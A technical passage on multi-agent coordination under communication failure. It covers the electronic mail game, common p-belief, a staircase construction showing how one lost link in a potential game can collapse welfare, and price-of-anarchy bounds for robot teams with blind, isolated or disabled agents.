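The argument then proceeds one message at a time. A second player who has received nothing thinks that the first game is probably on and chooses A. A first player who knows that the second game is on but has had no reply assigns probability $z$ to the other player having received nothing and therefore choosing A. B then earns at most $-4z + 2(1-z) = 2 - 6z$, which is below $-1$, while A earns at least 0, so the first player chooses A. A second player who has received one message but no answer to the confirmation faces the same odds and also chooses A, and the same reasoning applies to every length of exchange. With a 1 percent loss rate, the computers send 100 messages on average, and the players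 still never choose B.

Later work makes this result harder to dismiss as an artifact of the set-up, but also finds exceptions. *Faulty Communication* (Morris, 2002) shows that the result also holds with more realistic message timing and in some cases with more than two players. *Beneficial long communication in the multiplayer electronic mail game* (De Jaegher, 2015) finds that with many players, making more confirmations available can create equilibria with collective action where none existed before, because players may need only a few of them to act.

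Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, identify two conditions behind the failure. The players must choose after the messages have gone out, without having committed to a rule, and they must have different objectives. A designer of programmed machines can remove the first condition in advance by programming agent 1 to act once it has sent the instruction and agent 2 to act if it receives it. The pair then fails only when that one message is lost. If joint action gains 1 and a failed attempt loses $M$, then by Morris and Shin's calculation this rule is worthwhile when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(M+1)$, or about 9 percent for $M = 10$.

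Game-theoretic control complicates this answer because its agents choose online, by maximizing utilities. Programming them doesn't help if they are programmed to reason like Rubinstein's players, but the utilities can help. In the two-robot game with marginal-contribution utilities, each robot should join the swap if it thinks the other will join with probability above one third. Suppose that robot 1 has proposed the swap and heard nothing, and that robot 2 will swap if it has received the proposal. At a 10 percent loss rate, robot 1 calculates a 47 percent chance that robot 2 received it. This exceeds one third, so the unravelling never begins. Morris and Shin find the same effect when the two generals share the loss from a lone attack. The threshold is then $M/(2M+1)$, which is always below one half, compared with $M/(M+1)$ when the lone attacker bears the whole loss.

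### Agreement that is good enough

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, developed a weaker requirement, common $p$-belief, that explains these thresholds. It has the same infinite layers as common knowledge, but each layer requires a probability of at least $p$ instead of certainty. A joint rule is a strict equilibrium if each player would do strictly worse by departing from it. According to Morris and Shin, in a game with finitely many actions, a joint rule that is a strict equilibrium under common knowledge of the payoffs remains one under common $p$-belief for some $p$ below 1.

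An agent deciding whether to act may do worse with a long chain of confirmations than with one plain instruction. If agent 1 sends one message and expects no reply, the message's content is common $(1-\varepsilon)$-belief once it arrives. With a 5 percent loss rate that is 0.95, which is enough for a joint action with $M = 10$, where the threshold is about 0.91. With endless confirmations, the same channel never produces common $p$-belief for any $p$ of one half or more, because every exchange ends when an expected reply fails to arrive. Extra copies of the instruction do no such harm if the rule for acting ignores the replies. Three copies with independent 5 percent losses all fail about once in 8,000 attempts.

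Approximate belief works less well when agents choose from a continuous range, such as headings or meeting points. Morris and Shin place two people on a street who want to meet at one end in dry weather and at the other in wet weather. One sees the weather, and the other sees a forecast that is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. Each person's best position is a weighted average of the other's dry-weather and wet-weather positions, so each best response multiplies the gap between dry-weather and wet-weather positions by $1-2\varepsilon$. In every equilibrium the gap is zero, so both people ignore the weather. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a gap would halve in about 34 best responses.

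This example also depends on the utilities. Each person's payoff is higher when the *other* stands at the right end, so nobody gains directly from moving there. If a designer gave both people the sum of the two payoffs, following the weather and the forecast would give each an average payoff of $1-3\varepsilon$, compared with 0 for ignoring them. Engineers can change the payoffs in this way, although economists studying people usually can't.

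### Which control tasks need simultaneous agreement

Many control tasks don't require two agents to be certain of each other at any step. When agents take turns making best responses, only one acts at a time, so a lost message can waste a turn or prompt a bad move, but it doesn't break a joint action. Even the swap from (X,Z) to (Y,X) can happen in two stages, with robot 2 taking X once it learns that robot 1 has left. If that report is lost, X stays uncovered for longer. Such delays may be tolerable when the task is covering sites or charging batteries.

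This need arises in practice when a half-finished change is dangerous. *Cooperation with Disagreement Correction in the Presence of Communication Failures* (2014) considers vehicles that tell one another the highest level of cooperation their sensors can support. A lost message can leave them operating at different levels, for instance with one car following closely because it expects the car ahead to announce its braking. According to a known bound cited in the paper, any algorithm that uses $r$ rounds of messages has a probability of disagreement of at least $1/(r+1)$. With ten rounds, that probability is at least 9 percent, and getting it down to 1 percent takes at least 99 rounds. The bound is for the worst pattern of losses. Disagreement can be far less likely when losses are random and independent, but a designer who fears deliberate jamming can't assume they will be.

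Agents can cope with delay more easily than loss if they can plan around a deadline. Suppose a message is certain to arrive after one or two seconds, but the receiver doesn't know when it was sent. Under the traditional definition, its content never becomes common knowledge because the two agents never come to know it at the same instant. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) proposes a definition based on what the sender knows on sending the message and what the receiver knows on receiving it, whenever those events occur. In the paper's example, an emissary leaves one general around noon and takes one to two hours to reach the other. The attack is at sundown and needs an hour's preparation, so each general can safely prepare on sending or receiving the message. The paper does not extend this approach to the electronic mail game, where the message may never arrive.

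Without the deadline, strategic agents can fail to coordinate even when the message is guaranteed to arrive. Morris and Shin consider two generals who lose heavily for every moment they attack alone, and a message that takes either no time or $\varepsilon$ seconds, with equal probability. To be sure of company, the first general wants to wait $\varepsilon$ seconds longer after sending the message than the second waits after receiving it. The second wants to wait as long after receiving it as the first waits after sending it. No pair of waiting times satisfies both, so neither ever attacks. If the generals instead follow orders, the first to attack on sending the message and the second on receiving it, the first attacks alone for at most $\varepsilon$ seconds. Robots about to lift a beam together could use the same fixed rule if the beam tolerates a slight tilt. They could also agree on a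 start time if their clocks match and the message is sure to arrive before then.

Sometimes the designer can also arrange the task so that only one agent needs to be sure. Suppose two vehicles share a narrow junction and one of them holds the right to enter. To pass the right on, the holder stops outside the junction, then sends a grant, and stays out until it receives a grant in return. The other vehicle enters only after the grant arrives. If the grant is lost, both vehicles wait until a repeated grant gets through, which delays them but can't cause a collision.

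## One lost link in a potential game

An agent in a control game usually can't wait the way a vehicle that has not received its grant can wait outside the junction. When its turn comes, it must assign a value to each of its actions, and after a lasting link failure it lacks one of the inputs it needs to do so. Brown and colleagues ask whether a designer can write a general rule offline for filling in the missing input. They study the smallest possible failure, in which player 1 permanently loses the ability to observe player 2 while every other link keeps working, including the one from player 1 to player 2.

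For potential games in general, their answer is no. They construct games in which this one failure moves the group from the best joint action to one worth almost nothing, whatever rule player 1 uses and however little player 2 can affect player 1's payoff. They also prove that the damage is limited in some special cases, including one where, strangely, cutting more links repairs it.

### Putting a number on an unseen action

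Player 1 still knows its own utility function and sees everybody except player 2. For each of its actions it can therefore list the payoffs it might be receiving, one for each action open to player 2. It does not know player 2's utility function, so it can't tell which entry is the likely one. A proxy payoff is the single value that player 1 uses in place of its true utility, and an evaluator $f$ is the rule that computes this value from the list:

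$$\tilde U_1(a_1, a_{-12}) = f\big(\{\,U_1(a_1, a_2, a_{-12}) : a_2 \in \mathcal{A}_2\,\}\big)$$

Here $a_{-12}$ stands for the actions of everyone except players 1 and 2, and $\mathcal{A}_2$ is the set of actions open to player 2.

An acceptable evaluator must meet two conditions, which both compare two lists of possible payoffs, each sorted from lowest to highest. If every entry of the first list is larger than its counterpart in the second, the first list must get the higher proxy payoff. If the sorted lists are identical, they must get the same proxy payoff. The maximum, minimum, mean and sum all satisfy both conditions.

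The two-robot game shows how much the choice of evaluator can matter. Site X pays a robot 3 or 0 depending on where the other robot is, while robot 1's alternative, Y, always pays 2 and robot 2's alternative, Z, always pays 1. If both links fail and both robots use the same evaluator, they end up as follows:

| Evaluator | Proxy payoff of X | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 3 | X | X | 3 |
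| Minimum | 0 | Y | Z | 3 |
| Mean | 1.5 | Y | X | 5 |
| Sum | 3, against 4 for Y and 2 for Z | Y | X | 5 |

Taking the maximum amounts to assuming, as before, that the other robot has opted out, and taking the minimum amounts to assuming that it is already on X. The mean leads to the best arrangement, but only because 1.5 happens to lie between the values of Z and Y. If Y were worth 1.4, both robots would go to X. A designer might still hope to find a better evaluator that does well in every case.

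A three-player example in Brown and colleagues shows that this hope fails for games with no special structure. Each player chooses A or B, and players 2 and 3 share the same payoff. If player 3 plays A, player 1's payoff is 0.99 or 0 from action A and 0.01 or 1 from action B, depending on player 2's choice. If player 3 plays B, the payoffs are 0 or 0.02 from A and 0.01 or 0.03 from B. In both cases, when the payoffs for each action are sorted, every entry for B is higher than the matching entry for A, so every acceptable evaluator makes player 1 choose B. With the link working, best responses lead all three players to A, for a total payoff of 2.99, but without it they all end at B, for a total of 0.05.

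This result may not seem surprising, because player 2 can change player 1's payoff by almost the full range, and losing sight of an agent that important ought to hurt. The harder case is an agent that barely matters. Player 2 is $\epsilon$-inconsequential to player 1 if no change of action by player 2 can alter player 1's payoff by more than $\epsilon$:

$$\big|\,U_1(a_1, a_2, a_{-12}) - U_1(a_1, a_2', a_{-12})\,\big| \le \epsilon$$

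This must hold for all actions of all players. Player 1 then knows its own payoff to within $\epsilon$, even with the link down. If $\epsilon$ is zero in a potential game, losing the link does not change where best responses lead. One would expect a small $\epsilon$ to do little harm.

### The staircase

Theorem 5 of the paper shows that this expectation is wrong. Its proof is a game with three players and a step size $s$, which is 0.01 in the numbers below. Player 1 chooses a row, player 2 chooses one of three columns (0, 1 or 2), and player 3 chooses a level. The welfare $W$ is the potential, its highest value is 1, and players 2 and 3 both have $W$ as their utility. At level 0 the game looks like this:

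| Player 1's row | Player 1's payoff in columns 0, 1, 2 | The same payoffs, sorted | Welfare in columns 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.97, 0.94 | 0.94, 0.97, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.93, 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.98, 1.01, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.98, 1.01 | 0.98, 0.97, 0.97 |
| 2 or higher | 0.00, 0.04, −0.02 | −0.02, 0.00, 0.04 | 0, 0, 0 |

Changing the column never moves player 1's payoff by more than 0.06, so player 2 is 0.06-inconsequential to player 1.

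Suppose first that the link works. Player 2 does best in column 0 whether player 1 is in row 0 or row 1. Player 1 sees this and picks row 0, which gives it 1.00 in that column, compared with 0.98 for row 1. The welfare is 1.

Without the link, player 1 has to compare whole lists. Each sorted entry for row 1 is 0.01 larger than the matching entry for row 0, so the first condition requires every acceptable evaluator to prefer row 1. Player 1 would be right to prefer it if player 2 chose column 1 or column 2. But player 2 has no reason to choose either, and player 1 can't know that without player 2's utility function.

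This mistake alone lowers welfare by only 0.02, but the other levels make the loss far larger. Level $k$ repeats the pattern with rows $k$ and $k+1$ in place of rows 0 and 1, and with every positive welfare figure lower by $0.01k$. Each level above 0 also has a row $k-1$, whose payoff is 0.005 higher than row $k$'s in every column. In all three rows, player 2 does best in column 0. When the link works and player 2 is in that column, player 1's best row at any level $k$ above 0 is row $k-1$, and player 3's best level is the one with the same number as player 1's row. Players 1 and 3 therefore move down from any level to level 0, where the game has its only equilibrium.

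With the link down, player 1 instead prefers the row one above the current level, because each of the sorted payoffs in row $k+1$ is 0.005 higher than the corresponding payoff in row $k-1$. Player 3 still matches the row, so both players keep moving up. Starting from the best joint action, player 1 moves to row 1 and welfare falls from 1.00 to 0.98. Player 3 then moves to level 1 and welfare rises to 0.99. When player 1 moves to row 2, welfare falls to 0.97, and when player 3 follows, it rises to 0.98. Each pair of moves lowers welfare by 0.02 and then raises it by 0.01.

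The walk stops only when player 3 runs out of levels. The highest level, $M$, is the whole number that is at least $1/s - 8$ and less than $1/s - 7$, which is 92 when $s = 0.01$. After 185 moves player 1 is in row 93, player 3 is at level 92, and welfare is

$$1 - 2s - Ms = 1 - 0.02 - 0.92 = 0.06$$

Final welfare is lower when the hidden agent has less influence, because the staircase has more levels. With $s = 0.001$, player 2 can change player 1's payoff by at most 0.006, there are 993 levels, and welfare ends at 0.006.

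Neither player 1 nor player 3 has any sign that something is wrong. Every move by player 3 is a real improvement given what player 1 has just done. Player 1's true payoff at the bottom is 0.98, almost the 1.00 it started with, although the group has lost 94 percent of its welfare.

Theorem 5 also holds even if Player 1 chooses its evaluator after seeing the whole game. The measure of damage compares the best equilibrium after the failure with the worst one before it. This can understate the damage, but not here, because each version of the game has only one equilibrium.

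### Where the potential game hides the information

A potential game does not prevent this, because player 1's utility and the welfare are only guaranteed to rise and fall together when player 1 alone changes its action. In the table above, player 1's payoff equals the welfare plus an extra amount that depends only on the column: 0 in column 0, 0.04 in column 1 and −0.02 in column 2. When the link works, the extra amount is the same for every row, so it does not affect player 1's choice. When the link is down, an evaluator combines payoffs from different columns, so the extra amounts enter the comparison.

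The choice of baseline in a marginal-contribution utility causes the same difficulty. It does not affect an agent's behavior while the agent sees everyone, but it can after a link fails. If robot 1's baseline is opting out, the maximum evaluator sends it to X, as before. If its baseline is being at X, then X always gives a utility of 0 and Y gives 2 or −1, depending on robot 2, so the maximum evaluator sends it to Y. A designer who picks the baseline for convenience therefore also unintentionally determines how the robot behaves during an outage.

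### Why log-linear learning does not help

Log-linear learning gets the two robots out of their bad equilibrium because a better one exists. In the staircase game with the link down, the bad joint action is the only equilibrium, and best responses lead to it from every starting point. Replacing player 1's utility also means the game is no longer a potential game, so the formula showing that log-linear learning concentrates on the joint actions with the highest potential does not apply.

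Theorem 7 proves this. As the temperature goes to zero, log-linear learning spends nearly all its time in joint actions where pure best-response play can settle, and here the only such joint action has welfare 0.06. Brown and colleagues note that the same holds for many other ways of adding small mistakes to best-response play.

Theorem 7 covers only very low temperatures, though. The payoffs that drive the climb differ by about 0.01, and an agent choosing between two actions that far apart picks the better one 52 percent of the time at $\beta = 10$, 73 percent at $\beta = 100$ and 99 percent at $\beta = 500$. *Randomization to Balance Performance under Nominal and Compromised Communication* (Hill, Collins and Brown, 2026) studies higher temperatures in site-covering games in which no agent sees any other. It proves that, for any one game, some positive temperature keeps welfare close to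 the best while the links work and above zero when they fail. No single positive lower bound holds for all games, because agents with enough nearly worthless options can waste most of their random choices on them.

### When everyone has the same objective

The staircase depends on player 1's utility differing from the welfare by an amount that varies with the hidden action. A designer can remove that difference by giving every agent $W$ as its utility, which makes an identical-interest game. In the staircase game, player 1's lists would then be 0.93, 0.96 and 1.00 for row 0, and 0.97, 0.97 and 0.98 for row 1. Neither list is higher in every position, so different evaluators can choose different rows. The minimum still picks row 1, but the maximum picks row 0, the correct row.

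The maximum does well in identical-interest games because it amounts to assuming that player 2 will do whatever is best for player 1, which is also best for player 2 since both have the same utility. By Proposition 9, if player 1 uses the maximum, the best joint action remains an equilibrium and the failure creates no new equilibria. This holds even if player 2 is not inconsequential. However, new equilibria can appear if player 2 also can't observe player 1.

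Having a good equilibrium does not ensure that the agents stay in it. Theorem 10 gives an identical-interest game in which, for every acceptable evaluator, log-linear learning leaves the best joint action and ends with welfare near zero. In this game player 1 has two good actions, and which one is right depends on what player 2 is doing. Both actions have the same list of possible payoffs, so the second condition requires the evaluator to rate them equally. Player 1 therefore switches between them and is sometimes mismatched with player 2. Player 3 sees the mismatch and responds with a move that improves the payoff at that moment, and player 1 follows. From there, best responses lead only to another pair of good actions worth slightly less, where the same thing happens. With a step of 0.01, player 2 can change the common payoff by at most 0.02, but the welfare falls from 1 to 0.02 or less.

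### Hiding an agent from everyone

In that last game, player 1's confusion does harm because player 3 does not share it. Player 3 reacts to a mismatch that player 1 can't see, so the two are in effect maximizing different functions. Brown and colleagues therefore cut player 2's remaining links instead of restoring the lost one, so that no other player can see player 2, who still sees all of them.

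If all the others use the maximum evaluator, they again share one objective:

$$\tilde W(a_{-2}) = \max_{a_2} W(a_2, a_{-2})$$

Here $a_{-2}$ stands for the actions of everyone except player 2. Log-linear learning at low temperature leads the other players to the joint actions that maximize this objective. For each of these, player 2 has some action that brings the welfare to its highest possible value of 1. In an identical-interest game, an agent that is inconsequential to player 1 is inconsequential to everyone, so player 2's choice lowers the welfare by at most $\epsilon$. The welfare is therefore at least $1 - \epsilon$, which proves Theorem 12. In the game from Theorem 10, cutting one link can lower the welfare to 0.02, and cutting the others as well raises it back to at least 0.98.

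An extreme case helps explain the paradox. Suppose that no agent observes any other, every agent has $W$ and uses the maximum evaluator, and only one joint action is best. Each agent then picks its own part of that joint action, because $W$ already includes every agent's options. The two robots would reach (Y,X), with welfare 5, without communicating. Partial observation is riskier because agents respond to different views of the same situation.

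The paper suggests that if agent A is likely to lose contact with agent B, it might be wise to cut B's links to all other agents in advance, but that this should not count as design advice without further study. The caution is justified because both options have drawbacks. If the other agents wait until the link fails, they must all learn of the failure and drop B together, which requires them to agree over unreliable links. Cutting the links in advance avoids that problem but loses the benefit of B's messages when all the links work.

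The remedy also fails outside identical-interest games. In the staircase game, suppose player 3 loses sight of player 2 too and uses the maximum evaluator. Player 3's best level still matches player 1's row, player 1 still picks the row above, and welfare still ends at 0.06.

A later paper, *Achieving Robust Performance using Minimal Communication in Resource Allocation Games* (Collins, Hill and Brown, 2026), supports the general idea that more links can hurt. In its four-agent site-covering example, the only equilibrium under a sparse network is the best joint action. Adding a single link creates a second equilibrium with 80 percent of the best action's welfare.

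### Smaller games are safer

The staircase needs room. With $s = 0.01$, player 1 has 94 rows, player 2 has 3 columns and player 3 has 93 levels, which makes 26,226 joint actions. Theorem 13 shows that size matters in general. For a potential game with fewer than $k$ joint actions, a hidden agent that is $\epsilon$-inconsequential to player 1, and log-linear learning at low temperature, the welfare is at least

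$$1 - 8\epsilon(k-1)$$

The theorem covers bounded evaluators, whose proxy payoff always lies between the lowest and highest entries of the list. The maximum, minimum and mean are bounded evaluators, but the sum is not.

The proof measures how far the game with the lost link is from the original by comparing how much any agent gains in each game when it switches from one action to another. A bounded proxy payoff is wrong by at most $\epsilon$, so the gain, which is the difference between two payoffs, is wrong by at most $2\epsilon$. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011) had already shown in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* that if the gains in the two games never differ by more than $\delta$, log-linear learning settles on joint actions whose potential is below the maximum by at most $4\delta$ times one less than the number of joint actions. Setting $\delta = 2\epsilon$ gives the 8 in the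 formula.

This guarantee is very weak in practice. If the hidden agent can change player 1's payoff by at most one part in a thousand, a guarantee of 0.9 holds only for games with up to about a dozen joint actions. Three agents with two options each have 8 joint actions, which is within that limit, but with five options each they have 125, at which point the guarantee is zero.

A weak guarantee doesn't prove that games of that size can lose much welfare. With the same influence of 0.001, a staircase that stops once it has lost a tenth of the welfare needs about 1.1 million joint actions. The guarantee therefore protects games with about a dozen joint actions, while the constructed failure needs about a million. Neither result covers the range between, which would include many small robot teams, such as six robots with five options each (15,625 joint actions).

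Maddux and colleagues find a similar dependence on size for log-linear learning over a finite number of rounds. They let every agent act on utilities with a small bounded error, which covers proxy payoffs from a bounded evaluator. In their guarantee, the penalty for this error grows faster than the square of the number of joint actions. This penalty is also only an upper limit on the harm, so it is a reason for caution about large games but does not show that they perform badly.

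### A test for safe proxy payoffs

Brown and colleagues also give designers a test for a particular set of proxy payoffs in potential games with at least three players and a single equilibrium. The test scores each of player 1's actions by the highest welfare that any action of player 2 could produce, with the other players' actions fixed. The proxy payoffs are safe if the action they favour for player 1 is always among the highest-scoring. Proposition 14 states that, however influential player 2 is, the game then keeps its original equilibrium as its only one, and from every joint action some sequence of best responses leads there.

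In the staircase game, for example, the highest welfare at level 0 is 1.00 for row 0 and 0.98 for row 1. Safe proxy payoffs must therefore favour row 0, but every acceptable evaluator applied to player 1's own utility favours row 1, so all of these evaluators fail the test.

Safe proxy payoffs therefore exist for every potential game of this kind, but player 1 may be unable to compute them. The test uses the welfare function, and player 1 knows only its own utility, which equals the welfare plus an arbitrary term that doesn't depend on player 1's own action. Many welfare functions fit the same utility, so player 1 can't tell from its payoffs which one is correct.

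The designer could solve this by giving every agent the full welfare function, but each agent would then need more information. To compute its marginal contribution, a robot needs the values of the sites it can reach and whether another robot is on them. To compute the total welfare, it also needs this information for sites at the far end of the mine, which it may never visit, and the extra data has to travel over the same links. Later work instead tries to choose, offline, utilities or networks that are less affected when links fail.

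### Constructed games and agents without memory

An engineer could object that nobody would build the staircase game. The paper doesn't simulate typical games or estimate how often such a staircase occurs, so its negative results limit what can be guaranteed in general but don't show how an ordinary robot team would perform. Better guarantees are possible in games with more structure. In the resource-allocation games that Grimsman and colleagues study, the guarantee declines gradually as more agents go blind.

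Recent work on worst cases in other games strengthens the objection. Much of it concerns congestion games, in which each agent picks a route or resource that becomes worse for its users as more agents choose it. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) concludes that the equilibria behind worst-case bounds are likely to be rare, and that agents may avoid them by randomizing among their best options. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) examines a three-agent game that attains a standard worst-case bound and finds that a broad class of learning processes moves away from the bad equilibrium.

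The staircase game's bad equilibrium is not fragile in that way. It attracts play from every starting point, and randomizing among equally good options doesn't change the climb, because there are no ties along it. The game also doesn't depend on exact numbers. With $s = 0.01$ and the maximum, minimum or mean as evaluator, the preferences that drive the climb have margins of at least 0.005, so the group would still climb if every payoff changed by 0.002 in either direction. The game in Theorem 10 is easier to dismiss, because it needs two lists of payoffs to be exactly equal. If player 1 always broke the tie in the same way, player 2 could match it, and a group playing best responses from the best joint action would stay there.

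The paper acknowledges that it studies the loss of only one link. It also predicts that losing more links will make things worse, though Theorem 12 shows that this isn't always so.

The other limit, which may matter more, is that all the agents in the paper are memoryless. They choose from current payoffs alone, whereas real robots can remember the past. The theorems therefore don't cover one of the simplest responses to a dropped message, which is to assume that the missing agent's last communicated action still stands. This response also breaks the second condition on evaluators, because it picks an entry from the list according to which action produced it, and an acceptable evaluator ignores that.

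In the staircase game this simple rule would work perfectly. If the link fails while the group is at the best joint action, the last report player 1 received puts player 2 in column 0. As long as player 1 stays in row 0 and player 3 stays at level 0, player 2 has no reason to leave column 0, so the old report remains true. Player 1 wouldn't need to be certain of this. If it maximized its expected payoff and split the remaining probability equally between the other two columns, a belief above five ninths in column 0 would be enough to stop the climb. A sensor that measured player 1's own payoff would also work, since row 1 gives 0.98, 1.01 or 0.95 depending on the column, and a single accurate reading identifies player 2's action.

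None of this gives a general guarantee. The last report is reliable in this game only because player 2 never has a reason to move. As the example of the two robots showed, a report can be wrong if the other agent has moved since sending it. To fix a belief offline, the designer would have to know in advance which of player 2's actions to favour. Brown and colleagues leave the role of memory open, and suggest that a record of past payoffs might help most when all agents share the same objective.

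## Resource allocation when some agents cannot see the others

The staircase game has a potential but no other useful structure. Many robot team tasks have much more structure, because the agents divide up sites, targets or areas to watch, and a second robot at the same place adds little. In these problems, the worst-case guarantee falls in steps as agents lose sight of one another, and it never drops straight to zero as long as every agent keeps working.

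### Diminishing returns

Welfare is submodular if an action adds less when the others already cover more. For every agent $i$ and action $a_i$,

$$W(a_i, a_{-i}) - W(\varnothing, a_{-i}) \;\ge\; W(a_i, a'_{-i}) - W(\varnothing, a'_{-i})$$

whenever the others cover at least as much under $a'_{-i}$ as under $a_{-i}$. In the two-robot game, robot 1 adds 3 by going to X if the site is empty and nothing if robot 2 is there. The results below also assume that welfare is zero when everyone opts out and that covering more never lowers it.

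A valid utility game is a game with such a welfare function and utilities that respect two limits, a floor and a cap. Each agent's utility must be at least its marginal contribution (the floor), and the utilities of all the agents together must not exceed the welfare (the cap):

$$U_i(a) \ge W(a) - W(\varnothing, a_{-i}), \qquad \sum_i U_i(a) \le W(a)$$

Marginal-contribution utilities equal the floor. Another common design, equal share, splits each resource's value evenly among the agents using it, so the total equals the cap. If both robots are at X, each receives 0 under marginal contribution and 1.5 under equal share.

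Adrian Vetta proved in 2002 that when all agents see one another, every Nash equilibrium of a valid utility game has at least half the best possible welfare. The price of anarchy for the whole class is 1/2. The altered two-robot game has a ratio close to this limit.

### Blind, isolated and disabled agents

Grimsman and colleagues ask how much of Vetta's guarantee still holds when $k$ of the $n$ agents suffer a lasting fault. A blind agent can't see any other agent's action, but the others can still see its action, as when a robot's receiver fails and its transmitter works. An isolated agent can't see the others, and they can't see it. Blind and isolated agents keep working, and whatever they cover still counts towards the welfare, while a disabled agent contributes nothing. As in the earlier examples, an agent treats anyone it can't see as having opted out.

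With $k$ blind or isolated agents in any mixture, and no disabled ones, the price of anarchy for valid utility games is

$$\max\left(\frac{1}{2+k},\; \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

If the agents use marginal-contribution utilities and at least one of the $k$ is blind rather than isolated, the guarantee improves to $1/(1+k)$, or $1/n$ if nobody can see. For a large team, this gives:

| Blind or isolated agents | Any valid utilities | Marginal contribution, at least one agent blind |
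|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| 9 | 1/11 | 1/10 |

If even one agent is disabled, the guarantee falls to zero, because that agent may be the only one able to reach a resource worth more than all the others combined. This gives designers a reason not to program a robot to stop whenever it loses contact, unless carrying on would be dangerous. The robot may duplicate another's work if it continues without information, but stopping could leave the most valuable site empty.

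A five-agent example illustrates the different faults, which affect agents 3, 4 and 5. Each agent can cover its own site or a shared site worth 5. The agents' own sites are worth 1, 3, 2, 4 and 6, and all the agents use marginal-contribution utilities.

| Situation | Agents at the shared site | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Best joint action | 1 | 20 |
| No faults, worst equilibrium | 4 | 17 |
| Agents 3, 4 and 5 blind | 3, 4 | 15 |
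| Agents 3, 4 and 5 isolated, worst equilibrium | 2, 3, 4 | 12 |
| Agents 3, 4 and 5 disabled, worst equilibrium | 2 | 6 |

When agents 3 and 4 are blind, each compares the shared site's value of 5 with the value of its own site and chooses the shared site. Agent 5 stays at its own site, which is worth 6. Agent 2 sees that the shared site is occupied and covers its own, but if the three faulty agents are isolated, agent 2 may go to the shared site without knowing that others are there. Welfare is 75 percent of the best possible with three blind agents and 60 percent with three isolated ones. The guaranteed minimums are only 25 and 20 percent.

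### Where the 2 + k comes from

The proof starts from the worst equilibrium, which has welfare $W_{\text{ne}}$, and adds each agent's action from the best joint action, as if every agent could take both actions at once. Since covering more never lowers welfare, this combined arrangement has at least as much welfare as the best joint action. The proof then puts an upper bound on how much welfare the added actions contribute.

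If an agent can still see other agents, diminishing returns mean that its added action contributes no more than that action's marginal contribution given the actions the agent sees. By the floor, the agent would get at least this much utility by switching to that action. Since the agent is at an equilibrium, switching can't give it more utility than it already has. The added actions of all the sighted agents therefore contribute at most the sum of those agents' current utilities, which is at most $W_{\text{ne}}$ by the cap.

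A blind or isolated agent compares its options as if it were alone. The action it chose is therefore worth at least as much by itself as its action in the best plan, and no single action in the equilibrium is worth more than $W_{\text{ne}}$. But the cap gives no help here, because several of these agents may be counting the value of the same site. Each of them can add a full $W_{\text{ne}}$, so

$$W_{\text{opt}} \;\le\; W_{\text{ne}} + \underbrace{W_{\text{ne}}}_{\text{all sighted agents}} + \underbrace{k\,W_{\text{ne}}}_{\text{blind or isolated agents}} = (2+k)\,W_{\text{ne}}$$

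The argument does not depend on what the unseen agents are doing or how much influence they have. A blind agent can waste its own effort, but it can't undo what others have covered, and the site it covers keeps its value however the other agents respond.

General potential games lack this protection. In the staircase game, the welfare is zero if player 1 is in row 2 while player 3 is at level 0, so player 1's choice has value only in combination with player 3's. Because of this dependence, one mistaken move could set off the whole climb. The staircase game also violates the cap, since players 2 and 3 each receive the entire welfare as their utility.

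Grimsman and colleagues call the decline in their guarantee graceful. That is fair compared with the staircase, but the first isolated agent already reduces the guarantee from 50 to 33 percent.

### Whether it helps to be seen

The general formula treats blind and isolated agents alike. In a team of ten, blinding one agent removes nine one-way links and isolating it removes nine more, but the guarantee is 1/3 in both cases because, under some utilities, seeing a blind agent does not keep the others away from its site.

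Equal share is such a design. Suppose that $k$ of the $n$ agents are blind and all go to a central site worth 1, although each has a site of its own worth almost 1. The sighted agents see the crowd but join it anyway, because each earns $1/n$ there and would earn slightly less than $1/n$ at its own site. The welfare is then 1, while the best possible welfare in a large team is close to $2+k$.

Under marginal contribution, a robot has no reason to join a site that it can see another robot covering, because it gets no utility there. Suppose that robot 1 can cover A or B, robot 2 can cover A or C, and robot 3 can cover A or D. B and C are worth 1, A is worth slightly more, and D is worth almost nothing. The best plan sends robots 1, 2 and 3 to B, C and A, for a welfare of about 3. If robot 1 is blind, it goes to A, the others see it there and take C and D, and the welfare is about 2. If robot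 1 is isolated, robot 2 cannot see it and may also go to A. Robot 3 then sees robot 2 there and takes D, and the welfare is about 1.

In the proof, the sighted agents treat what the visible blind agents have covered as fixed and play a smaller game for the rest. Vetta's factor of two applies to this smaller game and is large enough to include one blind agent's share, so only $k-1$ extra shares remain.

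### The pattern of missing links

Real robots usually hear some of their teammates and not others, and counting blind and isolated agents doesn't capture this. Researchers have studied partial views in a simpler process, the one-pass greedy algorithm. The agents choose once each, in a fixed order, and each picks the action that adds the most to the earlier choices it can see. The result is at least half the best possible if every agent sees all earlier choices, but the guarantee drops to $1/n$ if no agent sees any.

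Gharesifard and Smith (2017), in *Distributed Submodular Maximization with Limited Information*, cover some of the cases in between. Their bound depends on the size of the largest clique, a group in which each member sees the choices of all earlier members. If $\omega$ of the $n$ agents are in this clique, the greedy result is at least $1/(n-\omega+2)$ of the best. The bound does not account for links among the agents outside the clique, so it is 1/6 for eight agents split into two separate cliques of four.

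Grimsman, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Information in Distributed Submodular Maximization*, get a sharper result by looking at who fails to see whom. The independence number $\alpha$ is the size of the largest group in which no member sees any other. The guarantee depends on a fractional version of it, $\alpha^*$. To compute $\alpha^*$, give each agent a weight so that the weights in any clique add up to at most 1, and make the total as large as possible. The worst-case ratio then lies between

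$$\frac{1}{\alpha^*+1} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{\alpha^*}$$

For the two cliques of four, $\alpha^*$ is 2 and the exact guarantee is 1/3, twice the figure from the largest clique. In many networks $\alpha^*$ equals $\alpha$, but five agents linked in a ring have $\alpha=2$ and $\alpha^*=2.5$, because each agent can have a weight of one half.

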